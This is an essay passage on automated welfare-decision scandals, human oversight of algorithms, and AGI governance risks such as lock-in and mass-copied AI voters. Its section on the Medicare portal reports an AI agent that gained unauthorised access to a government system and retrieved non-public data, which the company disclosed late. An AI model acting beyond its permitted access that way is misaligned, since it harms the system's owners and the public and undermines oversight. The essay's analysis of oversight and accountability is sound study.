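The Robodebt scheme had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016, according to the summary of the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department to warn that the scheme was taking money people did not owe. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that year, but the problems he identified concerned matters such as communication, fees and the handling of vulnerable people (BTW Media, 2026). The government kept using income averaging even though it had legal advice that the practice was unlawful and the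 tribunal that heard benefit appeals repeatedly rejected it. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so the next claimant's lawyer might never learn of them.

The government stopped raising Robodebt debts from averaged tax data alone in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began. Deanna Amato, a Melbourne woman, had taken her case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded that it could not lawfully establish a debt that way. It cancelled the remaining debts in 2020 and settled a class action in 2021 for about A$112 million. The government elected in 2022 had promised voters a royal commission. In the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Evidence from her inquiry led to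 the class action being reopened, and in June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further A$475 million. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, which works out to an average of A$3,800 each before the company that funded the lawsuit takes its part.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office paid working parents an allowance towards childcare and checked their entitlement afterwards. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the highest-scoring applications went to an official who could not see why they had scored highly. Officials then asked for documents. A missing form or an underpaid contribution could cost a family its entire allowance, including money it had already spent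 on childcare.

Suppose a family received €10,000 for the year and had paid €200 too little of its own share. A proportionate correction might have taken back a few hundred euros, but the tax office could demand the full €10,000. The model selected some of the parents who faced this rule, but people wrote and applied it, and fraud teams also selected parents without the model. Automation therefore played a smaller part in the Dutch affair than in Robodebt.

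*Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (NL Times, 2020) reports that from 2012, parents in the Netherlands with incorrect paperwork were treated as fraudsters and lost their childcare allowance without being told why. According to *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews, 2024), tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused between 2004 and 2019. A committee led by Mariëtte Hamer counted at least 3,532 children taken from affected families and concluded that many would have stayed at home if the tax office had behaved differently, according to *Dutch child benefits scandal led to thousands of forced family separations* (NL Times).

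A lawyer for some of the parents, the National Ombudsman, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws together exposed the affair. The Ombudsman called for compensation in 2017. That same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax office, advised in a memo that the office had acted unlawfully in one large group of cases and should pay the parents back. Her superiors set the memo aside. The country's highest administrative court was also slow to correct the problem, upholding the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

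The first parliamentary inquiry into the Dutch childcare benefits scandal reported in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part (DutchNews, 2020). The cabinet resigned the next month. A second inquiry followed because the first had established what happened but not how it could have happened (Dutch House of Representatives, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*). When the second inquiry reported in February 2024, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation. The couple who had been its first witnesses were still fighting to get their children home (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

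### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013, and cut about a third of its staff around the same time. MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. The claimant then owed the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone accused of fraudulently collecting $2,000 would owe $10,000, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS also searched old claims, going back six years when it first went online, according to Michigan Public (2017).

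By mid-2015, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud had flagged 53,633 cases. The state later reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). *Those Wronged By Unemployment System Get Their Chance* (Gorchow, 2019) gives the number of people wrongly found to have committed fraud as 37,000. A lawyer for some of them thought earlier errors might bring the total to 50,000.

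Claimants and the legal clinics that helped them were the first to see the pattern. They sued in federal court in April 2015, and that August the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone, as it had for 22 months. The suit for damages took far longer. The state argued that the claimants had missed a six-month deadline, and the Michigan Supreme Court did not reject this argument until April 2019. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people, roughly one in twelve of those wrongly accused. The agency had separately refunded about $21 million. People whose money the state took before 9 September 2012 could not join the suit.

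### Who corrected the errors

All three governments stopped the automated decisions and paid compensation, which is evidence against the view that democratic institutions will fail at the first automated injustice. But the decisions continued for just under two years in Michigan, more than four in Australia and about seven in the Netherlands. Compensation took years more, and it is of limited use to someone who lost a home in the first year and waited a decade for it.

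Elections did less to correct these failures than Goldstein and Salib's account of democracy would suggest. In May 2019, Australian voters re-elected the government that ran Robodebt, six months before it conceded in court. The Dutch cabinet resigned two months before an election, but the prime minister's party won and he led the next cabinet. Voters had the most effect in Australia in 2022, when the change of government led to the royal commission and, through it, the larger settlement. Lawsuits, parliamentary questions and newspaper reports led to most of the other corrections. The limited role of elections is consistent with selectorate theory, which predicts protection only for a majority. The 433,000 people affected by Robodebt were under 2% of Australia's population.

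The cases also bear on whether governments neglect people they don't need. Robodebt and MiDAS harmed people who were, or had recently been, out of work. The state got little tax from them at the time, yet courts still made it pay. The Dutch parents, who received the allowance because they were working, waited longest for redress, so being useful to the state did not protect them. This counts against a simple version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which a government treats people well because they pay tax. It does not refute their actual argument, which is about what happens when nearly everyone is in the position of the unemployed.

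Human officials have a mixed record as a check on automated decisions. Taylor and Palmen objected, as the clerks in the imagined disability agency might, and their superiors overrode them. Their written objections mattered later because inquiries could use them to establish what the departments had known. An AI official might keep a fuller record than they did, but it would be evidence only if someone outside the agency had the right to read it and could understand it.

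### Whether human overseers catch the errors

Many governments have responded to cases like these by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned decisions made solely by machine, some explicitly allowed officials to disagree with the machine, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these requirements with experiments on how people use automated advice and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They are poor at telling good advice from bad, and they defer to bad advice and override good advice.

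He adds that a failed safeguard can be worse than none, because an agency can use the presence of a human overseer to justify adopting a faulty system, then blame that person when it goes wrong. He would instead require the agency, before adopting a system, to show that it is suitable, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

In a review completed in 2017, Michigan's unemployment agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. If the cases were otherwise alike, human involvement roughly halved the error rate, though almost half the accusations involving staff were still wrong. But staff may have handled cases with more evidence of fraud, in which case their involvement reduced the error rate by less than this.

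Experiments that included civil servants had less gloomy results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants made decisions about teachers' employment using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the same was true in the third study, where all the participants were civil servants.

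In the second study, participants followed a poor prediction more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, again whether it came from a person or a machine. The civil servants did not do this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, which had recently reached its height, had made them alert to discrimination. If so, a public scandal can improve oversight, though nobody knows for how long. The studies also don't show how many errors officials would catch, and an official who trusts a machine only as much as a colleague may still trust it too much.

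Language models may be harder to check because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received sound advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, even though all the doctors had been trained in using AI and were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small, but the doctors were experts working in their own field and had recently been warned that AI can be wrong.

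In a larger experiment on hiring, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Neither experiment involved civil servants. Officials who had to defend their decisions before a tribunal might check the advice more carefully, though heavy caseloads and tight deadlines might prevent this.

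### Where governments use AI now

Most current government AI is at the first of the four steps of delegation, in which AI advises and a person decides. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. Much of this is office work such as summarising documents and searching records.

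It is unclear how much AI assistants help civil servants. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In a separate evaluation, the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity. Self-reported time savings are weak evidence, and civil servants may use the time they save to write more memos.

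An automated tool that only advises officials can still do damage. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a tool built for the US Department of Veterans Affairs used a language model to mark contracts for cancellation. The tool read only the beginning of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The department replied that its staff reviewed every contract before cancelling it, but Green doubts this kind of safeguard.

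The best evidence of an improved public service comes from Swedish breast cancer screening. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to one in which AI first scored the scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. In results published in 2025, screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings for the AI group. In the final results from January 2026, slightly fewer women in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76.

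Radiologists kept the final decision, and the AI mainly determined where they focused. Screening also has a test that benefits offices lack. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious scan was cancer, and a missed tumour usually becomes apparent eventually. If an agency wrongly accuses a claimant of fraud and she pays without appealing, the agency will record the case as a success.

The second step is carrying out decisions. Ordinary software has paid pensions and sent letters for decades, but governments are only starting to use AI agents for this work. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to build an assistant for its GOV.UK website, beginning with help for jobseekers. An assistant that guides people through a claim can affect the outcome even if it decides nothing, because someone who gets the wrong guidance may never apply.

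The later steps, where machines make decisions and enforce them, mostly use fixed rules instead of AI. Australia's system for enforcing jobseekers' obligations automatically suspends payments when somebody misses a requirement. In April 2022 parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but nobody changed the software to allow for it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that 964 people had lost their payments this way by July 2024. Far fewer people were affected than by Robodebt, but these cancellations happened while the royal commission into Robodebt was taking evidence and publishing its findings.

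Queensland's roadside cameras come closer to enforcement by AI. The state's auditor reported in 2025 that the AI had made more than 200 million assessments in a year, looking for drivers who were holding phones or not wearing seatbelts, and that these led to about 114,000 fines. People checked the images before the state fined anybody. Almost all the decisions the AI made without human review were to let a driver go, so errors in those decisions did not cause wrongful fines.

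Amsterdam abandoned an automated welfare system before fully adopting it. After the childcare affair, the city spent years trying to build a fair model to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* reported in 2025 that an early version wrongly flagged too many migrants. The developers corrected this, but in a live trial the new version wrongly flagged too many Dutch citizens and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding errors, so the city dropped it.

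Outsiders could judge Amsterdam's model because the city disclosed how it worked, which is rare. A British parliamentary committee found in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records in the official register of algorithms. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reported that Services Australia had published 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols when the national auditor examined it. The agency had also not fully carried out the royal commission's recommendations on data matching. The 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) also included a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, publication of the rules behind it, and a body with power to audit such systems. American federal agencies have had to meet similar standards for "high-impact" AI since April 2026, including testing, human oversight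 and a way to appeal, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive them.

### The Medicare portal

The same Australian agency was involved in a different sort of case in 2026, in which a company's AI breached a government system. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and ministers described the impact as relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

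OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia staff first looked at the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

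A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon apologised and said the company had delayed because it wanted to establish more facts first. He promised that OpenAI would in future notify those affected at once, and said it was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also accepted that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

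Less than four weeks passed between the email and the hearing, which is very fast by Robodebt's standards. The delay came before the email, when only the company knew. Robodebt's victims at least received a letter demanding money, but here the government's ability to hold anyone to account depended on the company choosing to notify it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, Reuters reported in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

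The government was not entirely open either. On 18 September the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. This became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, requested the correspondence and the minister released it on 23 November.

Albanese announced on 10 November that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The government plans mandatory reporting and a regulator able to impose significant penalties, with a bill due in 2027. The review also raised the possibility of making it an offence for a company to fail to prevent harm by its AI, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), though the government has not released the full report. The published recommendations only ask officials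 to consider reporting duties (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026), so Australia is relying on Kwon's promise until parliament passes a law.

### How far this carries over to AGI

Anyone with old payslips could demonstrate Robodebt's mistake, and a lawyer could explain it to a judge in a few sentences. An AGI would be very unlikely to make the same mistake. Its mistakes would be rarer and harm fewer people, but they would probably also be subtler and might be harder to prove. If it misjudged a claimant after weighing hundreds of facts about her, she might have no document, such as a payslip, that proved it wrong.

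Capable AI could also help claimants. Most people who received a Robodebt letter had no lawyer and no way of knowing that tribunals had already rejected income averaging. A competent AI adviser could have told them within minutes and drafted their appeals. The government would have found four hundred thousand appeals in the first year much harder to ignore than the few it faced, provided the tribunal could hear them.

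The main fault in Australia was that the government continued the scheme despite legal advice against it, and better technology would not have fixed that. An AI official trained to obey the law might have refused to issue the debts, but one that simply did what the department wanted would have issued them faster. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models were more likely than people to follow dishonest instructions.

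The research on oversight probably understates how hard it would be to oversee AGI, because most of it concerns systems that a careful expert could outperform. Suppose an AI official gets 99% of yes-or-no decisions right, a human overseer gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 11% of cases, and the AI will be right in 11 of every 12 disagreements. An overseer who wanted the fewest mistakes would always defer to the AI, and so would catch none of its errors.

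She could still be useful if she stopped trying to outperform the AI case by case. She might investigate a small random sample in depth, interviewing claimants and checking facts the AI never saw, or look for groups who were losing more often than they should. Michigan's agency discovered how bad MiDAS was only when it reopened the files.

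## Could citizens still change institutions run by AGI?

Michigan's agency could act on what it found in its files because courts and legislators still had the power to change the system. Anyone who expects democratic institutions to evolve under AGI has to explain who would change them. In the imagined disability agency, AI officials could rewrite their own procedures every night, or the company that supplies them could release a new model. Either could change the agency a great deal without any voter taking part. Citizens would have even less say if somebody had permanently fixed the agency's goals.

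### How AGI could fix an institution's goals

Nobody has kept a human institution's goals unchanged for very long. Founders die, successors disagree with them, officials have interests of their own, and foreign armies invade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. The result would be lock-in, in which a society's rules or values can no longer change, or could change but almost certainly never will. They claim that this is feasible, but not that it is likely.

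Written rules preserve goals poorly because they don't cover every case. For example, nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of gene editing. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

Computers can copy such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and using the majority value for each digit. If each of three copies of a digit has a 1% chance of damage, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

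An AI official's goals could still drift as it learns from experience. To guard against this, the institution could keep an AI judge in storage. When a new kind of case arose, it would start the judge from its original state, give it the necessary facts and ask for a ruling. It could also start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order and see whether they agreed. In the disability agency, a judge created in 2040 could rule in 2140 on an illness unknown in 2040. If some argument kept changing the judges' minds, an institution that feared change enough could withhold it from them, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology.

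The institution would also have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution", whose military and economic power nobody can contest. Loyal AIs would do all its essential work, so it would not rely on human supporters, who could desert. The AIs would far outnumber people, so the institution could watch everyone. It might need to prevent only a few things, such as weapons of mass destruction and the rise of a rival of similar strength.

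Lock-in requires AI whose goals are close, though not necessarily identical, to the founders' own, and developers cannot yet produce that reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think developers probably could with enough time, partly because a dominant institution could ban competing AI and test its own as slowly as it liked. Lock-in also requires somebody to become dominant, which could happen if most of the world's major powers agreed to set up such an institution. The founders could first make the institution secure for a few decades and use that time to make it secure for centuries.

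### A bill of rights or a tyranny

The stored goal could be that people make all future decisions democratically, or that everyone reveres a particular religion. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking hold later. An institution could resist every change except those made through approved routes, such as voting. AI police that put down any coup but obeyed any lawfully elected parliament would protect elections better than human police ever have.

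The founders would have to define an election, though. In 1900, New Zealand was the only self-governing country where women could vote in national elections. If founders elsewhere had stored their idea of democracy that year, their judges might have treated the campaign for women's votes as an error to correct. Founders could let voters amend the definition, but then a majority could vote to end elections.

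Every constitution involves this choice. Constitutions carried out by people have been easier to correct because judges, officials and soldiers change their minds along with everyone else. An AGI judge that was reset to its original state for each case would not change its mind, and a system built to detect drift might not be able to tell whether an official had been corrupted or voters had changed their minds.

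### Would democracies let one institution dominate?

Goldstein and Salib consider lock-in mainly a question about institutions, not technology. They point out that no institution in history has had the dominance that the lock-in argument assumes, and that democracies exist partly to prevent it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals might agree to create a dominant institution anyway, by jointly building AIs to enforce a compromise between their values, so that they wouldn't have to trust one another. But contracts, elections and legislation already let rivals make commitments of various strengths and lengths, and Goldstein and Salib see no clear reason to prefer a permanent one.

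People might accept a permanent authority in return for peace if they expected AGI to make wars and revolutions much more frequent. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that if these upheavals kept happening at their usual intervals but on a digital timescale, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them. A country that now has a violent upheaval every 80 years would have one about every ten months if AGI made events move 100 times as fast. Nobody knows whether AGI would speed up wars as much as it speeds up research, since armies still have to move and factories still have to build weapons.

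Goldstein and Salib's reply also applies only within a liberal democracy. Separated powers in one country cannot stop another country from becoming dominant, and an autocracy that became dominant first would have had no separated powers to overcome.

### Removing bad governments when voters cannot tell

Goldstein and Salib argue that the power to remove a government is more valuable the less anyone knows about the future. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who valued democracy for letting people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. Losers accept election results because they may win next time, so no policy is final. Even without knowing which policy is best, voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. AGI would widen the range of possible mistakes, and a dictator who lived much longer could keep bad policies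 in place for much longer.

Elections correct mistakes only if voters are more likely to vote out bad governments than good ones. Suppose each new government is equally likely to be good or bad. If, at each election, voters remove a bad government with 80% probability and a good one with 20% probability, the country will have good government about 80% of the time in the long run. If voters can't tell the difference and remove either kind with 50% probability, it will have good government only 50% of the time, which is no better than choosing governments by lot, even if ballots are secret and votes are counted honestly.

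Voters would still notice if their payments stopped or their hospitals closed. They would be less likely to notice if AI judges slightly favoured the company that built them, or if the disability agency quietly discouraged new claims. They would also depend on offices run by AI officials for figures on crime, income and health. A country could reduce this problem by having a separate organisation, with a different supplier's AI and some human investigators, check a random sample of the figures. But it would have to set this up while voters could still tell whether the checks were honest.

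If every party relied on the same AI officials, voters who noticed a problem could not fix it just by electing a new government, because the new ministers would inherit the same officials. Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because it provides ways to change institutions, such as legislative reform and constitutional amendment. With AI officials, that power would have to include replacing the model or rewriting its instructions, and the country would need another supplier or trained staff able to take over.

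### How copied voters could outnumber people

Human citizens could also be outvoted in free elections if AIs gained the vote. A country could refuse to let any AI vote, but some AIs might have a good claim to that right. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI, Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. She has no say in the laws and economic rules she lives under, and her company doesn't let her develop political views in case they anger customers. If Emma has the same interest in political participation as a human adult, denying her a vote may wrong her as it would wrong a person.

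But Emma's owner could create more voters by copying her. If 100 million people voted and all of them opposed a proposal, its backers would need 100,000,001 copies to pass it. Real electorates are divided, so a much smaller number would usually be enough. If 48 million people supported the proposal and 52 million opposed it, 4,000,001 copies would pass it.

A company could copy an AI quickly and shape its preferences much more precisely than parents can shape a child's. A child takes about 18 years to reach voting age and may then vote against everything its parents believe.

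Running millions of AGI copies on polling day could be cheap. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, running four million copies for an hour would cost $40 million, and running 100 million would cost $1 billion. In 2022 there were only enough suitable chips for a few million copies, but manufacturers could make more if there was demand, and computing has become much cheaper over the decades.

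If each copy of an AGI system had a vote, a campaign with twice as much computing power could cast twice as many votes. Goldstein and Salib warn that whoever could buy the most computing power would in effect buy the election. In selectorate theory's terms, a leader would then need the support of the owners of computing power instead of half the population, and would lose the incentive to provide public goods. Goldstein and Salib's case for democracy relies on that incentive.

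"One person, one vote" requires officials to count the persons, which they might not be able to do if AI systems could vote. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), imagines a humanlike AI that can divide and merge at will. If each copy gets a vote, the AI can divide before an election and merge again afterwards. If all the copies share one vote, those that want to live separately have almost no representation. Merging would restore their representation, but for them it might be like dying. *Artificial Persons* (2026) doubts that there is any clear answer to how many persons such a system contains.

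### Rules for AI voters

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of minds. Goldstein and Salib suggest several ways to do one or the other.

The simplest option is to deny the vote to AIs that act for a particular person or company, since their votes would only duplicate their principal's. This would exclude most AI agents like those sold today. But it would reward anyone who could build AIs that seemed independent and still voted as their maker wished. Election officials would have to distinguish an AI secretly trained to support a party from one that came to support it after considering the arguments. Auditors already struggle to find hidden loyalties in AIs, and they would have to check millions of voters.

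A legislature could instead cap the share of the total vote that AIs cast together. This would stop them from outvoting everyone else, but even a low cap would leave them with a great deal of power if they voted as a bloc. With a cap of 20%, the side they backed would need only 37.5% of the human vote to win. With a cap of 10%, it would need about 44%. Within the AI share, whoever ran the most copies would still have the most votes. The cap would also treat genuine AI citizens badly. If a billion of them shared the weight of 25 million votes, each would have a fortieth of a vote.

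Limits on copying address the cause more directly, but Bostrom and Shulman accept that a government would need to monitor private computers to enforce them. They suggest using AI inspectors that would report any crime and forget everything else. The inspectors' code would be published so that everyone could verify how they worked. Encryption might still hide some copies, and others could run abroad. A state able to inspect every computer would also have much of the surveillance power that a dominant institution needs. Bostrom and Shulman add that the law might restrict the political power of illegally made copies to remove the incentive for making them, but this would penalise the copies for something their maker did.

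Goldstein and Salib also mention requiring random variation in the political views of new AIs, or giving all of them basic liberal values. Random variation would stop makers from winning votes by copying AIs, but only if it covered the views that determine how they vote. A maker might vary the copies' opinions on minor subjects and keep their party loyalty the same. As for the second rule, most people would welcome voters who respected free speech, but whoever wrote the official list of liberal values would help decide what the new voters believed.

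Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules into constitutions. They argue that all sides should prefer rules against vote-buying when a contest to buy votes would be expensive, uncertain and ruinous for everyone. Their argument is most convincing before anyone knows who would win.

Constitutional protection would also make mistakes harder to correct. If AIs had a fifth of the vote and an amendment required two-thirds, AIs voting together could block any amendment with the support of just over a sixth of human voters. If people had set the cap too high, they might never be able to lower it.

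The order in which a country acts therefore matters, because it could give AIs the vote later if it had wrongly refused, but would struggle to take the vote back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that although rights for digital people could prevent great injustices, some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. It recommends first researching which rights would be desirable and under what conditions. Meanwhile, AIs without the vote could still be protected from cruelty, or even have the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. But waiting would be unjust to Emma and millions like her if they already deserved the vote, and people who benefited from their exclusion could always say that more research was necessary.

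### Daily rules and elections every four years

Even if only people could vote, they might vote too rarely to keep up with an AI agency. An agency that revised its rules once a day would make about 1,460 revisions between elections held four years apart. Voters would then judge all of those revisions, and everything else the government had done, with a single vote. By the time they objected to a rule from the first year, hundreds of later rules might depend on it.

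Legislatures already let agencies write detailed rules that voters don't read. But agencies run by people work slowly enough for journalists, lawyers and opposition parties to find the worst rules before the next election. Robodebt's critics needed months to understand a simple calculation. If the agency had changed the calculation every night, each appeal would have been about a rule it had already replaced.

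One remedy is to slow the agency down where speed has little value. Parliament could let the AI officials change the layout of a form immediately, but require six months' notice and a vote before they changed who qualified for the allowance. AI officials could not safely have the final say on which changes were important enough to need a vote. Parliament could also make important rules expire unless it renewed them, though there would have to be few enough for members to read. Delay would do much more harm in fields such as cyber defence, where an attacker could exploit the six months.

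### AI delegates for citizens

The other remedy is to help citizens act faster. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that would read every bill and vote on it according to the citizen's preferences. This form of direct democracy would replace voting for representatives every few years. The paper's model is deliberately simplified. Some of the necessary infrastructure already exists in Estonia, where 99% of people have a digital identity and online voting has been available since 2005.

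Delegates would sometimes misjudge what their owners want. This might do little harm if the errors were random. If 52% of citizens support a bill and every delegate has a 5% chance of voting the wrong way, the bill still passes with 51.8%. But if the delegates all run on one model that is slightly biased against the bill, the errors may all go the same way. If 5% of the supporters' delegates vote against it and every opponent's delegate votes correctly, the bill gets 49.4% and fails. The company that made the model would have decided the vote, perhaps without meaning to.

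*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 AI personas that estimated how people who abstained would have voted, in 363 scenarios drawn from national elections and participatory budgeting, where residents choose which local projects to fund. Inaccurate estimates could change results much more under standard majority voting than under methods designed to represent voters more fairly. This suggests that the counting method could limit the damage from AI delegates that represent people poorly, although a vote on a single bill leaves less room to divide the outcome fairly than a budget with many projects. *Generative AI voting* (2024) rejects using AI as a substitute for people who abstain, because AI cannot reproduce how life experience and personal choice shape a human vote.

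Even a more accurate AI delegate would vote on the views its owner held when it last learned them. People often change their minds by arguing with others or hearing from someone a law would harm. If delegates did all the arguing, citizens might stop forming new opinions for them to represent. Delegates could also let people in the majority feel they had included a minority without ever listening to anyone in it.

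The losing side also needs to be able to accept the result. Anyone can understand an election in which each person casts one vote and officials count the votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that this makes people's equality concrete and transparent, whereas an AI that infers preferences from what people say weighs those preferences in ways that hardly anyone can interpret. It notes the objection that people also give self-serving reasons for what they do. But a voter who chooses for bad reasons still knows how she voted and can vote differently next time.

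Delegates would be safer as advisers and advocates than as voters. A loyal adviser of the kind Duvenaud hopes for could alert its owner within a day of a new rule's publication, early enough for her to object before other rules came to depend on it. She would need to be free to choose and replace her delegate, because one controlled by a ministry or a large platform could leave out whatever its controller wanted her to miss. She would also have to keep making up her own mind, but after approving 99 recommendations in a row, she may pay no more attention to the hundredth than the caseworker did.
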